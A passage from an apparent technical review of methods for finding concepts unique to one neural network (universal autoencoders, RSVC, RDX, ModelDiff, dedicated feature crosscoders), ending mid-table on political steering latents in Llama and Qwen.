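Two models could use a latent equally often but on different images. Thasarathan and colleagues therefore also counted co-fires, where a latent fires for all three models on the same patch. Among each model's 1,000 strongest latents, co-fires made up about 34% of firings for SigLIP, 33% for the ViT and 27% for DINOv2. For the top hundred or so latents, they made up between 50% and 80%.

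The lower figure for DINOv2 suggests that it shares fewer features with the other two. Some latents fire only for DINOv2, and these respond to lines converging towards a vanishing point, scenes tilted to the left or right, corners of box-like objects and the brims of domes. Other latents fire only for SigLIP, such as one that responds to both star shapes and the printed word "star".

These differences fit how the models were trained. DINOv2's training rewards consistent outputs for different views of an image, which could favour geometry, and SigLIP's training links images to words. But Thasarathan and colleagues did not test this explanation by training a model with a different objective, or check, as RSVC does, whether a regression could recover DINOv2's perspective concepts from SigLIP's activations. A latent that never fires for SigLIP shows only that this autoencoder did not find the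 concept there.

### Whether shared concepts matter more

Thasarathan and colleagues also found that the more often a latent co-fires, the more important it tends to be. The correlation was 0.63 across all latents and 0.89 among those that co-fired more than 1,000 times.

"Importance" here means a latent's energy, unlike in RSVC. Energy is the squared length of the latent's output direction after multiplying it by the latent's average coefficient, and it measures how much the latent contributes to reconstructing the activations. A feature can account for little of the activations and still be essential to the output, as in the example from Lampinen and colleagues.

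The two quantities are also related by construction, because both grow with how often a latent fires. Suppose latent X fires on 10,000 patches, of which 3,000 are co-fires, and latent Y fires on 100 patches, all of them co-fires. X has 30 times as many co-fires, although Y is shared more consistently. If both fire equally strongly and have output directions of the same length, X also has 100 times the average coefficient and 10,000 times the energy.

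A concept that seldom fires can still be shared by every model. *SharedSAE* (2026) describes a single dictionary for four language models. Some of its latents are active on fewer than 100 of 100,000 tokens, and for some of these, the 15 strongest activations fall in the same 15 places in all four models. But infrequent latents tend to be less reproducible. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), latents that change with the random seed fire on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones.

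Deleting shared features gives more direct evidence that they matter. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) studied five copies of GPT-2 small at three points in training. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.74% to 5.71% over that period. Setting all the universal neurons to zero changed the models' predictions substantially, while zeroing all the non-universal neurons had little effect.

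This gap is hard to interpret. Taken literally, it means GPT-2 small can lose about 94% of the neurons in question with hardly any change, which would be very surprising. The biggest effects came from universal neurons in the first layer. Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons for individual words are concentrated in the first two layers, so part of the damage may be that the model can no longer identify the current word.

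Gurnee and colleagues give less direct evidence that universal neurons are important. These neurons tend to have larger weights than others in the same layer. Training penalized large weights, so a neuron that still has them is probably useful.

These results are consistent with the few important unique concepts that Kondapaneni and colleagues found with RSVC, because a correlation of 0.63 leaves room for many exceptions. If universality and importance followed a bivariate normal distribution, about one in five concepts that are one standard deviation below average in universality would still be more important than average, and about 0.7% would be in the top tenth for importance. The real distribution is probably less regular, but even a share that small would be a fair number of concepts in a large dictionary.

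The universal autoencoder is also likely to miss such exceptions. Each of the three models supplies coefficients for reconstructing all three, which makes nine combinations. A concept that all three models have can reduce the error in all nine, but a concept that only DINOv2 has can help only when DINOv2 both supplies the coefficients and is the model being reconstructed. Since only a few latents can be active at a time, training will usually favour the shared concept. Thasarathan and colleagues acknowledge this bias. They also found that only 23% to 38% of the universal latents, depending on the model, closely matched a latent in an autoencoder trained on that model alone. So the universal dictionary isn't simply the shared part of the individual ones, and counting its latents is a poor way to estimate how many unique concepts a model has.

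### Making room for unshared concepts

Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025), in *SPARC*, made sharing compulsory. For each input, their autoencoder adds up every latent's score across the models and keeps the same 64 latents for all of them. They tested it on DINOv2 and on the separate image and text halves of CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions, and counted how many of these three sources each of the 8,192 latents was active for:

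| Method | All three | Two | One | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPARC | 84.4% | 0% | 0% | 15.6% |
| SPARC with separate selection for each source | 43.6% | 48.8% | 7.6% | 0% |
| Universal sparse autoencoder | 45.3% | 33.6% | 17.7% | 3.5% |

The zeros in SPARC's row come from the selection rule and don't mean that the models have no concepts of their own. With separate selection and no other change, more than half of the latents were active for only one or two sources.

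The latents that remain in SPARC are much better aligned across sources. For each latent, Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues compared the labels of the images that activated it most in each source. The overlap averaged 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.22 for the universal sparse autoencoder. SPARC was slightly worse at reconstructing each source from its own coefficients, with a normalized error 0.03 to 0.06 higher. Some of the lost detail could be unique concepts, because a concept that only one source has must either take up one of the 64 places for every source or go unrecorded.

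Their tests also show how much a universal autoencoder's results can depend on the setup. With these three sources, it explained only 11% of the variance in DINOv2's activations, compared with 77% in the original experiment on ImageNet. A dictionary that reconstructs a model's activations so poorly can't reliably show which concepts the model has.

Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, took the opposite approach and gave unshared concepts a place of their own. Their autoencoder has one dictionary for all the models and a private one for each:

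activations ≈ shared coefficients × shared dictionary + private coefficients × private dictionary

For each latent, a gate between 0 and 1 sets how much of the coefficient goes to the shared dictionary, and the rest goes to the private one. Training also rewards the shared dictionary for reconstructing the activations by itself, so the private dictionaries mostly represent what the shared one does not reconstruct.

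On a ViT, SigLIP and DINOv2, the shared dictionary alone explained about 54% of the variance on average, the private dictionaries alone 11%, and both together 60%. Adding the private dictionary raised the variance explained by 4 percentage points for the ViT, 6 for SigLIP, and 6 to 12 for DINOv2, depending on whether Zhu and Luo measured it on the original activations or on the resized version they used for training. An ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on one model at a time explained 71%, so the combined dictionaries miss a good deal, possibly including some concepts unique to one model.

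DINOv2's private concepts mostly concern geometric structure and spatial patterns. This agrees with the perspective lines and corners that Thasarathan and colleagues found. The two methods separate shared from unshared concepts differently, so either result is less likely to be an artefact. SigLIP's private concepts look like typical examples of things people have words for, and the ViT's are textures and fragments of shapes that help distinguish classes.

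Zhu and Luo then trained a simple classifier on each model's activations and measured which concepts its predictions depended on. Shared concepts explained the predictions much better than private ones did. With only the ten most influential shared concepts, the classifier gave the same answer as with the full dictionaries 62% to 88% of the time. Without those ten, agreement dropped to between 26% and 48%. The private concepts therefore matter less as a group, at least to this kind of classifier, though a single private concept could still matter a lot for a few classes.

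Zhu and Luo suggest that the private dictionaries pick up concepts that some but not all of the models share. When they added SigLIP to a set containing a ViT, DINOv2 and the convolutional network ConvNeXt, the variance explained by the shared dictionary fell from about 58% to 54%, and the variance explained by the private dictionaries rose from about 11% to 15%. The split also depends on a setting that controls how sharply the gate separates shared from private concepts, and Zhu and Luo know of no principled way to choose it.

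The choice of models seems to matter less when the set is larger. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) ranks 162 vision models by how universal their features are. Rankings based on random subsets of 32 models had a median rank correlation of 0.97 with the full ranking. When the comparison left out models with the same type of architecture, the correlation with the original scores was still 0.83. A model's tendency to have unusual features therefore seems fairly stable, but surveys of three or four models are too small to benefit from this.

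## Experiments with a difference planted in advance

When researchers compare two ordinary networks, they don't know which concepts really differ, so they can't check a low similarity score against the right answer. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes the same problem for language models and adds that checking by human experts doesn't scale. Researchers can avoid the problem by training two networks so that a certain concept is useful to only one of them. They then know what a comparison should find.

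*LLM GerryMandering* (2026), which tests methods for auditing language models, uses a version of this idea called the plasmode approach, which plants a known effect in real data while keeping the data's structure. Some of the datasets contain no planted effect, so every detection there is a false alarm. In the others, researchers can count how many of the planted effects a method finds. A full test of a method for finding unique concepts would count both false alarms and misses, but most existing tests mainly check whether the method finds what was planted.

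### The pink square

Kondapaneni and colleagues planted a concept to test RSVC, their method of predicting one network's concepts from another's activations. They trained two ResNet-18s from scratch on NABirds, a dataset of bird photos, and added a 20-pixel-wide pink square at a random place in some of the photos. For the first network, the square appeared on 70% of the photos of the common eider, a sea duck, which made it a strong clue to that species. For the second, it appeared on 50% of the photos of every species, so it carried no information about the bird. The first network should therefore learn to use the square and the second to ignore it.

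It matters that the second network was also trained on photographs with squares, because a network trained without them might still respond to a bright pink square through its neurons for colours and edges. With squares on half of all photographs, training discourages this response in the layers that classify the species.

For the test, every photograph of a common eider had a square. RSVC cuts photographs into patches, and only some patches of each eider photograph contain the square. The coefficients of a square concept therefore still vary from patch to patch, which is necessary for a correlation to be meaningful.

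One of the first network's concepts for the common eider clearly responded to the square, and its similarity score was about 0. The regression from the second network underestimated the concept's response to patches with squares and overestimated its response to patches of plain background, so it could not distinguish the two.

A method that gave everything a low score would also pass this test. Kondapaneni and colleagues therefore checked two other eider concepts, one for the bird's black and white pattern and one for a background of water, and both still had very high similarity. This is good evidence that RSVC responds specifically to the planted difference. But the method extracts ten concepts per class and the paper shows only these three, so the other seven could include false alarms. The test also used only one pair of networks.

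Both networks were about 34% accurate on the test photographs, so their overall accuracy does not reveal that one of them had learned to detect a pink square.

The square has nothing to do with ducks. Researchers call a feature like this a shortcut if it predicts the right answer in the training data but would fail elsewhere. The first network might well label a photo of a gull beside a pink square "common eider". Kondapaneni and colleagues give no importance score for the square, but the network probably relies on it, since the square is linked with the species. So a concept can be unique and important and still be a defect, in which case the network without it is better. Neither score separates a useful discovery from a shortcut, so someone has to look at the images and judge.

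Shortcuts might be harder to isolate with RSVC in other architectures. *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that some neurons in convolutional networks, the family that includes ResNets, encode only misleading features, but that a clear set of such neurons is harder to find in vision transformers. RSVC works with directions instead of single neurons, which may help, but nobody has reported a pink-square test on a transformer.

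### Counting mistakes on synthetic data

A test with a single square can show that a method works, but not how often it fails. Dhimoila and colleagues came closer to measuring an error rate by simulating two models whose activations were linear mixtures of known factors, with 50,000 training examples. The two models shared every factor in one version of the data, some factors in another, and none in the last. The researchers repeated each experiment five times with different seeds.

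They first trained a separate sparse autoencoder for each model. The autoencoders recovered every private factor, where recovery means a correlation of at least 0.8 with the true factor. But only 2.5% of the shared factors had the same entry number in both dictionaries, because nothing in the training ties one dictionary's numbering to the other's. A researcher who compared the dictionaries entry by entry would wrongly conclude that almost every factor was unique to one model.

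Dhimoila and colleagues then trained each autoencoder's coefficients to reconstruct the other model's activations as well. The share of correctly matched factors rose to 97.5%. When the models shared only some factors, the autoencoders still recovered 98.8% of those private to one model. This is mildly reassuring about dictionaries that cover several models at once, such as the universal sparse autoencoder, because their training favours shared concepts and might have erased private ones.

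The conditions were favourable, though, because the dictionaries had enough entries for every factor, the private factors were independent of one another, and the mixing was linear. Even so, the variance explained fell from 99.4% to 84.7% when the models shared only some factors. A dictionary with too few entries might well drop private factors altogether.

The researchers could also use this set-up to count false matches, where a statistical test declared an entry shared without support from the true factors. The test made no false matches in any of the five runs where the models had nothing in common. When the models shared some factors, it made an average of 1.8 per run. A false match could hide a concept that only one model learned.

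### Changing the training data

Researchers can also change the training data of a real network. They then know what they changed, but not exactly which concepts should differ as a result. Kondapaneni and colleagues compared a ResNet-18 trained on NABirds with three others:

| Change to the training data | Accuracy of the changed network | Accuracy of the original | Dissimilar concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
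| Leave out 169 classes of waterbirds | 25% on all birds | 34% on all birds | Slight increase |
| Add Stanford Cars, a set of car photographs | 37% on birds and cars | 26% on birds and cars | Large increase, in both directions |
| Train on ImageNet first, then on NABirds | Not reported | 34% on all birds | Largest increase |

The increases are relative to a pair of networks that differed only in random seed and had highly similar concepts. When a network had not seen some of the classes, the researchers kept its earlier layers fixed and retrained the final classification step on the full set. The fall to 25% therefore reflects activations that are less useful for telling birds apart.

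The waterbird result is nearly the reverse of the pink-square result. The two pink-square networks were equally accurate, even though one had a concept that the other lacked. In the waterbird experiment, accuracy differs by nine percentage points, but there are only a few more dissimilar concepts. Perhaps the remaining species have most of the same beaks, wings and colours, so the network represents waterbirds only a little less precisely across many concepts. That would fit the finding that concepts of medium similarity account for most of the difference between networks, but Kondapaneni and colleagues did not test this explanation here.

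It makes sense that a network trained on cars would have concepts that a bird network lacks, such as the Mustang's racing stripe, which the regression from the bird network sometimes confused with the colour blue. But the network trained on birds and cars also became worse at predicting the bird network's concepts, which is harder to explain because it had seen all the same birds.

To find out why, Kondapaneni and colleagues looked at some of the bird network's poorly predicted concepts. Most were hard to interpret, including one related to sandy textures. They then looked for the concepts whose replacement changed the output most, and found one for orange cars and one for yellow cars. The bird network seems to sort cars by colour, while the other network has concepts for particular makes and models.

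Training on cars may have taught the network to discard some colour information, because colour helps to identify birds but is much less useful for identifying car models, which are sold in many colours. Random pink squares taught a network to ignore squares in a similar way. This could explain the orange and yellow cars, but not the sandy textures. Another possibility is that learning about cars left less room for fine distinctions between birds, because the last layer has a fixed number of neurons. Training a wider network on the same data would help to test this. Kondapaneni and colleagues say that their own account is incomplete and needs further analysis.

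The examples also call for caution, because the researchers partly picked them by hand. They kept the quarter of concepts whose replacement affected the output most, took the 15 with the largest drop in similarity, and then chose the ones that were easiest to interpret. The last step favours differences that have a name, so a typical difference between networks may be much less clear than the racing stripe. Even among the chosen examples, a concept related to Mercedes cars was hard to interpret.

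ImageNet pretraining produced the most dissimilar concepts, as one would expect from a large and varied set of extra photographs. It also changes several things at once, including the amount of training and the weights the network has when it starts learning about birds. Kondapaneni and colleagues conclude that larger changes in training lead to more dissimilar concepts. They plot the distributions but don't count the concepts in them, so we can't tell how many more there are.

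### Comparing neighbours instead of concepts

RDX, the method from *Representational Difference Explanations*, looks for images that are neighbours in one network but not in the other. Suppose the networks are A and B. For each image i, Kondapaneni and colleagues rank all the other images by their distance from i in A's activations, and do the same for B. The nearest image has rank 1. Ranks solve the problem that distances in two networks come in different units. If D_A and D_B are the two ranks of image j as a neighbour of image i, the difference between the networks for that pair is

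G = tanh(γ × (D_A − D_B) / min(D_A, D_B))

where tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and γ, which the researchers set to 0.05 or 0.1, controls how quickly it reaches the ends of that range. G is negative if the pair is closer in A.

Dividing by the smaller rank makes the function "locally biased". For example, a pair with ranks 500 in A and 600 in B has the same gap of 100 as a pair with ranks 1 and 101. But the first pair is far apart in both networks, while the second is a nearest-neighbour pair in A and not especially close in B. With γ = 0.1, G is about −0.02 for the first pair and −1 for the second.

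The next step turns G into the strength of a link between the two images:

F = exp(−βG)

With β = 5, the value the researchers use, the first pair gets a link of about 1.1 and the second gets about 148. A pair that is equally close in both networks gets a link of 1.

Spectral clustering then divides the images into groups, cutting weak links where possible and keeping the groups reasonably balanced. RDX creates one more group than it needs and discards the one with the weakest links, because the networks agree on those images. From each remaining group, it displays an image and its most strongly linked neighbours in a grid of nine.

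In RDX, a concept is the set of images in a grid. A grid is easy to look at, but it can't capture a concept that varies by degree. Kondapaneni and colleagues give the example of roundness, which RDX would have to split into several groups.

The binary success rate scores the grids by the share of their image pairs that are closer in A than in B. Nine images form 36 pairs, so a grid in which 30 pairs are closer in A scores 0.83. Pairs chosen at random from two unrelated networks would score roughly 0.5.

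### Tests of RDX on known differences

The first test compared the early and final versions of the network for 3s, 5s and 8s. Their NMF displays were almost identical. On the project's website, Kondapaneni and colleagues turn the comparison into a matching game where readers guess which version each display comes from. K-means, a standard method for sorting data into groups, did no better than NMF. A sparse autoencoder did worse because its displays looked tidier for the less accurate version, which made that version seem like the better one.

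RDX's displays did differ, showing unusual 3s, 5s and 8s that only the early version places close together, and clean groups of difficult 3s and 5s that only the final version has. The final version's groups included no grid of 8s. To check this, the researchers trained a simple classifier on each version's activations. The two classifiers agreed on 98% of the 8s but only 95% of the 3s and 5s, so there was less difference to find among the 8s.

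Kondapaneni and colleagues then planted differences in other digit networks. They trained one network with every 5 labelled as a 3, and another with every 9 labelled as a 4. They also trained pairs of networks on data that included upside-down or mirrored digits. These flipped digits kept their original labels in one network's training data and had new labels in the other's, so the first network should mix normal and flipped digits and the second should separate them.

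RDX's grids showed the expected difference in every comparison. For example, they showed normal and upside-down 6s, 7s and 9s together for the network that had learned to give both the same label. With NMF or K-means, at most two of the six grids in a comparison were related to the planted difference.

One test of RDX on photographs used a bird classifier that first scores each image on 112 human-defined concepts, such as "spotted wing", and then chooses a species from those scores. One concept was deleted from the list, and the shortened list was compared with the full one. This is the most precisely known of the planted differences, because the rest of the list stays the same. When "spotted wing" was deleted, RDX found groups that mixed spotted and unspotted wings in the shortened list, and groups with mostly spotted wings in the full one. A version of NMF that allows negative activations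 produced indistinguishable grids unrelated to spots.

RDX had a higher success rate than the other methods throughout. The paper mostly plots the scores, but it gives exact figures for the comparison of an ordinary digit network with the one that learned to label 5s as "3". RDX scored 0.80 and 0.82 in the two directions on one version of the success rate, and 0.95 and 0.97 on the other. One version uses ranks and the other uses rescaled distances, but the paper's table and text differ on which gave the higher scores.

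RDX has an advantage here because it selects images that are closer in one network than in the other, which is exactly what the success rate measures. NMF and K-means are designed for a different purpose. The researchers also chose γ based on its success rate on one comparison from each group of experiments.

A high success rate doesn't guarantee that a method has found the planted difference either. A variant of RDX that uses rescaled distances scored above 0.8 on both versions of the measure when used to find groups unique to the ordinary digit network, but only one of its three grids showed the planted difference, a clean group of 3s. Kondapaneni and colleagues recommend looking at the grids as well as the scores. The grids are better evidence here, even though they depend on a person's judgement.

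### DINO, DINOv2 and the alignment step

The researchers then applied RDX to ordinary models. On photographs of gibbons, siamangs and spider monkeys, DINOv2's groups mostly follow the kind of primate, including a group of siamangs in varied surroundings. DINO's groups depend more on where and how the animals were photographed, such as siamangs on grass, animals behind fences, distant animals among branches, and blurry pictures taken from videos or through glass. Kondapaneni and colleagues suggest that DINOv2 may be less biased by the background. But simple classifiers trained on the two models' activations were almost equally accurate, at 91.8% for DINO and 92.1% for DINOv2, so the difference in grouping hardly matters for identifying these three primates.

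The accuracy gap was larger for mittens, socks and Christmas stockings, where DINO scored 93.3% and DINOv2 scored 96.5%. DINOv2 arranges mittens by orientation and has a separate group for children's mittens. DINO separates Christmas items from children with Christmas items, while DINOv2 mixes them. Each model therefore has groups that the other lacks, even though DINOv2 is more accurate.

These results come from RDX with an optional alignment step. Two networks can contain the same information but give it different weight. For example, leaf colour might account for most of the variation in one network's activations and very little in the other's. Images with similar colours would then be neighbours only in the first network, although a regression could predict the colour from either. To remove such differences, the researchers train a matrix M that maximises the CKA similarity between AM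 and B, and then compare AM with B. They train M on 70% of the images and use the other 30% to choose the best version.

A comparison of CLIP with a copy fine-tuned on wildlife photographs from iNaturalist shows this effect. Without alignment, RDX found a group of maples in autumn colours that seemed unique to CLIP, but the group disappeared when alignment was used. Both models can represent autumn leaves, but the fine-tuned copy gives them less weight.

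Other differences remained after alignment, and they make sense given the fine-tuning, which had taught the copy to tell species apart. In the fine-tuned copy's five grids of maples, 43 of the 45 images belonged to the most common species in their grid, compared with 25 of 45 for the original CLIP.

Alignment brings RDX closer to RSVC, whose regression ignores any difference that a linear map can undo. But two different matrices may align the networks equally well and lead to different groups. Kondapaneni and colleagues report aligned results only for the ordinary models, not for the planted differences. A network that learned to label 5s as 3s may still have activations that distinguish the two digits. RDX's success on that network shows that it can detect a changed arrangement, which is a weaker result than detecting a missing concept.

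### Planted differences and ordinary ones

Planted differences are usually easier to find than natural ones. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 language models, each fine-tuned for a narrow purpose. The fine-tuning left readable traces in the models' activations even on unrelated text, and these overpowered the traces of ordinary chat training. The paper concludes that such differences are artificially strong, and recommends mixing in as much unrelated training data as possible when planting them. The pink square is an extreme case because it is conspicuous, it points to a single species, and the other network specifically learned to ignore it. RSVC could find every pink square and still miss a subtle difference in how two networks represent hands on a barbell.

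Planted differences also can't show how common unique concepts are in ordinary models, because the researchers decide how many to plant. How common they are affects how much a low similarity score can be trusted. Suppose a method finds 90% of unique concepts and wrongly flags 5% of shared ones in tests with planted differences, and has the same error rates in an ordinary network with 10,000 concepts. If 10% of those concepts are unique, the method flags 900 correctly and 450 wrongly, so two in three flags are right. If only 1% are unique, it flags 90 correctly and 495 wrongly, so fewer than one in six is right.

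## Interventions that test whether a unique concept drives predictions

Researchers test whether a unique concept affects its network's answers by changing the concept inside the network, or the input that triggers it, and checking whether the output changes.

### Why an importance score is not enough

RSVC's importance score, which comes from concept integrated gradients, measures a concept's contribution to one class at a time. But the prediction depends on which class scores highest, and the same concept may contribute just as much to another class. In the espresso example, foam contributed 6 points to a total of 8. If the class "cup" scores 7 for the same photograph, and foam contributes 6 points there too, then removing the foam leaves "espresso" with 2 and "cup" with 1. The network still predicts "espresso" with a one-point lead, even though foam supplied most of its original score.

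Importance scores may also fail to add up to what the network computes. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, tested this for seven methods of extracting concepts. For each class, they multiplied each concept's coefficient by its importance, added up the results, and compared the sum with the network's own score. If an explanation faithfully reflects the network's computation, the two scores should agree for every class.

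They ran the test on a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on Caltech-101, a collection of object photographs. Their main error measure is the share of probability that the rebuilt scores put on the wrong classes, from 0 to 1. CRAFT, the method RSVC's concept extraction is based on, had an error of 0.878, close to the 0.883 of an explanation made of random concepts with random importances. But CRAFT's rebuilt scores picked the same top class as the network 90.6% of the time, so checking only the top class would have made the explanation look good. A sparse autoencoder had the lowest error, 0.195.

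Some earlier checks could not have detected the problem. Kumar and Ahuja took a perfect explanation, built from the network's own final weights, and replaced its importances with random numbers. A measure from earlier work still gave the explanation a perfect score because that measure never uses the importances.

The result for CRAFT doesn't carry over directly to RSVC. CRAFT calculates importance differently, and Kumar and Ahuja attribute much of the error to applying concepts found on images of one class to images of another, whereas RSVC mostly stays within one class. But RSVC's scores are still exact only for the reconstructed activations, so a separate test is needed to show whether the concept matters to the output.

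Kumar and Ahuja give two reasons to distrust the obvious test, which is to delete the concept by setting its coefficient to zero. First, this may not remove the concept cleanly, since the change can affect other concepts. Second, the altered activations may be unlike any that real images produce, and a highly non-linear network can respond to them unpredictably. The second problem is smaller in the last layer, where only a linear step remains.

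### The replacement test

Kondapaneni and colleagues replace a concept instead of deleting it. Model 1 is again the target model, and model 2 the predicting model. For each of the ten concepts in a class, the test goes as follows:

1. Copy model 1's table of concept coefficients, U₁.
2. In the copy, replace the concept's column with the values that the regression predicted from model 2's activations. Leave the other nine columns alone.
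3. Multiply the altered table by model 1's dictionary, W₁, to rebuild the activations.
4. Run the rebuilt activations through model 1's final classification step, and record the class scores and the predicted class for each patch.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 with values predicted from model 1's own activations, and compare the two sets of results.

Step 5 provides the baseline. If the researchers compared the altered outputs with the original ones instead, they would count the regression's errors as a difference between the networks.

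The comparison uses three measures. The first is the average distance between the two sets of rebuilt activations. The second is the KL divergence between the outputs, which measures how far one set of class probabilities is from another and is zero if they are identical. The third is the share of patches for which both versions predict the same class.

Some simple algebra shows what to expect. Suppose that for one patch, the regression predicts a coefficient of p from model 2 and q from model 1. Only one concept has changed, so the rebuilt activations differ by (p − q) times that concept's direction, and the score of any class differs by

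(p − q) × w

where w is the concept's weight for that class. Suppose foam has a weight of 2 for "espresso", and the predictions are 1 from model 2 and 2.8 from model 1. The swap then lowers the espresso score by 3.6. If the weight were 0.1, the same error would lower the score by only 0.18.

As similarity fell, the distance between the activations grew. The outputs also diverged more when the concept was highly important, but the class scores hardly changed for concepts of low importance, however poor the prediction was. Whether the predicted class changed depended on both similarity and importance. Kondapaneni and colleagues found roughly the same trends in all four pairs of networks.

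The formula makes these trends largely unavoidable in the last layer, so they are not very surprising. The test is more useful for individual concepts. A correlation can be low because the regression does badly on patches where the concept is barely present, and these errors might not affect the output. The replacement test rules this out for the mixed-fruit concept, which had one of the lowest similarity scores among concepts that noticeably changed the output.

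DINO and MAE, the two transformers fine-tuned on bird photographs, had similarity scores that dropped less from the same-model baseline than those of the other three pairs, but their outputs changed by about as much. Kondapaneni and colleagues can't tell whether the dataset or the pretraining made the outputs so sensitive. The dataset is a plausible cause. Bird species often differ only in small details, so a slightly wrong value for one of these details could change the answer.

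The paper's main conclusion concerns the combined effect of many medium concepts, but Kondapaneni and colleagues replace only one concept at a time. Errors in several concepts could add up or cancel out, so these single replacements don't establish the combined effect. Replacing all the medium concepts at once, and then only the unique ones, would test the conclusion directly.

A positive result also applies only to the target model. Even if the mixed-fruit concept affects how ViT-S classifies strawberry patches, ResNet-50 may still classify them correctly.

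### Changing the images instead

An earlier method intervenes on the images and doesn't require looking inside the networks. In *ModelDiff*, Shah, Park and colleagues (2022) compare two training recipes by estimating which training images each one relies on. For each recipe, they train many networks on random subsets of the training images. Then, for each test image, they fit a regression that predicts the networks' performance from which training images were included. The regression's weights, θ, show how much each training image matters for that test image.

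The next step removes whatever the two recipes have in common:

residual = θ₁ − (the part of θ₁ that points in the same direction as θ₂)

Principal component analysis then finds the main patterns in these residuals, and each pattern identifies a group of test images that the two recipes handle differently. A person looks at the group, guesses which feature is responsible, and adds that feature to other images to see how the networks respond.

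In one comparison, ModelDiff examined ResNet-18s trained with and without data augmentation (randomly cropping and flipping the training images). It found a group of salamanders with yellow and black spots. When Shah and colleagues laid yellow dots over test images, average confidence in "salamander" rose by 14% in the networks trained with augmentation, but only 2% in the others. Augmentation had strengthened this shortcut while also raising overall accuracy from 81% to 89%.

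ImageNet pretraining weakened one shortcut and introduced another in ResNet-50s trained to tell landbirds from waterbirds. Adding a yellow square made the networks without pretraining 12% more confident in "landbird" and the pretrained ones slightly less confident. Adding human faces to the background raised the pretrained networks' confidence by up to 4% and had no significant effect on the others.

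ModelDiff averages over many networks, so an accident of a single training run is unlikely to show up as a difference between recipes. For the same reason, it can't find a concept that only one particular network has. Unlike RSVC, it also doesn't locate the feature inside the network.

### A crosscoder with reserved places

For language models, the fullest set of interventions comes from Jiralerspong and Bricken. They first had to find suitable concepts, and a standard crosscoder is poorly suited to this because its training favours shared latents. Researchers judge whether a latent is exclusive by comparing the lengths of its output directions for the two models:

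relative norm = ‖direction for model 1‖ / (‖direction for model 1‖ + ‖direction for model 2‖)

A value of 1 means the latent contributes only to model 1, 0 means only to model 2, and 0.5 means equally to both. When Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a standard crosscoder on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the 500 latents most biased towards Llama averaged only 0.89, so even these helped to reconstruct Qwen.

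Their alternative, the dedicated feature crosscoder (DFC), divides the dictionary into three parts before training starts. One part is for model 1 only, one is for model 2 only, and the third is shared. Training minimizes

loss = ‖A₁ − (UₛW₁ + U₁V₁)‖² + ‖A₂ − (UₛW₂ + U₂V₂)‖² + αR

Here A₁ and A₂ are the two models' activations. Uₛ contains the coefficients of the shared latents, whose output directions are W₁ in model 1 and W₂ in model 2. U₁ and V₁ are the coefficients and directions of the latents reserved for model 1, and U₂ and V₂ are those for model 2. If latents stop firing, the last term, R, trains them to reconstruct whatever the others miss. The constant α is 0.03.

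U₁ appears only in the first error term, so a latent reserved for model 1 can't reduce the reconstruction error for model 2. This removes the pressure for it to become shared. The design resembles Zhu and Luo's private dictionaries, but the researchers fix the number of exclusive latents in advance instead of using a learned gate. The main version has 131,072 latents, with 5% (about 6,550) reserved for each model. Training will push toward using all the reserved latents, even if the models differ in only a few ways.

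Llama and Qwen also split text into tokens differently. One model may treat "1989" as a single token while the other splits it into "198" and "9". Jiralerspong and Bricken match the shortest stretches of text that line up and use each model's activations at the last token of the stretch. This worked for 99.2% of a sample of 1,000 texts. They trained on 100 million pairs of these activations from the models' middle layers, half from web pages and half from chats.

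### A test with 2,048 known concepts

To check the design, they simulated two models with 2,048 known concepts, where each concept was a random direction in a 256-dimensional space. Each model had 2.5% of the concepts to itself, for a total of 102 exclusive concepts. To imitate a different architecture, they applied a random linear transformation and a small shift to the second model's version of every concept. They counted a concept as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the concept's true direction (identical directions have a similarity of 1).

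The DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than either a standard crosscoder or a variant from Mishra-Sharma and colleagues that sets some latents aside for shared concepts. Its advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer entries than there were concepts, which is probably usual for real models. All three designs learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, and the DFC had the shortest delay.

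The DFC usually also produced more false positives. Some were shared concepts in an exclusive part of the dictionary, and others were latents that matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good trade-off for a safety audit, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one, but that depends on how many harmless features there are to check. The simulation also favors the method, because its two models differ by a linear transformation that a crosscoder can learn. Real models may represent the same concept in ways that no linear transformation connects.

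### Steering both models

Nobody knows the true list of exclusive concepts in Llama or Qwen, so Jiralerspong and Bricken rely on steering. They add a latent's direction to a model's activations while it generates text to amplify the concept, or subtract the direction to suppress it.

Their exclusivity score measures whether a latent's steering effect carries over to the other model. They train a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, separately from the crosscoder, and use it to translate the latent's direction. They then steer each model with its own version of the direction, at strengths from 0 to 10, on open prompts such as "Tell me something". Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus rates how similar the effects are, from 1 (completely different) to 5 (nearly identical), and

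exclusivity = 6 − similarity

Scores for the DFC's exclusive latents clustered towards 5. Scores for the standard crosscoder's most exclusive latents fell into two groups, with many at only 1. Shared latents scored about the same with either design.

An exclusivity score of 5, the highest, is weaker evidence than it seems that a concept is unique to one model. Steering with a latent for floating islands made Llama describe a floating island resort, while the translated direction made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user", so the latent got the top score. But Qwen can surely represent floating islands, and the linear map more likely translated the direction badly. A random sample of latents with the top score includes hiking trails and winter weather for Llama, and leap years and the web framework Django for Qwen. Jiralerspong and Bricken call the score a proxy and list the quality of the map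 among its weaknesses.

### The political latents in Llama and Qwen

The best-known results involve two latents with clear political effects. Qwen normally refuses to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. When the researchers suppressed the latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), Qwen gave a more truthful answer, and when they amplified it, Qwen produced propaganda. In Llama, amplifying a latent for American exceptionalism turned a balanced answer into a strong assertion of American superiority, while suppressing it had no notable effect.

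Jiralerspong and Bricken measured both effects on 30 prompts each, with Claude 4.1 Opus as the judge:

| Latent | Effect in Qwen | Effect in Llama |
|---|---|---|
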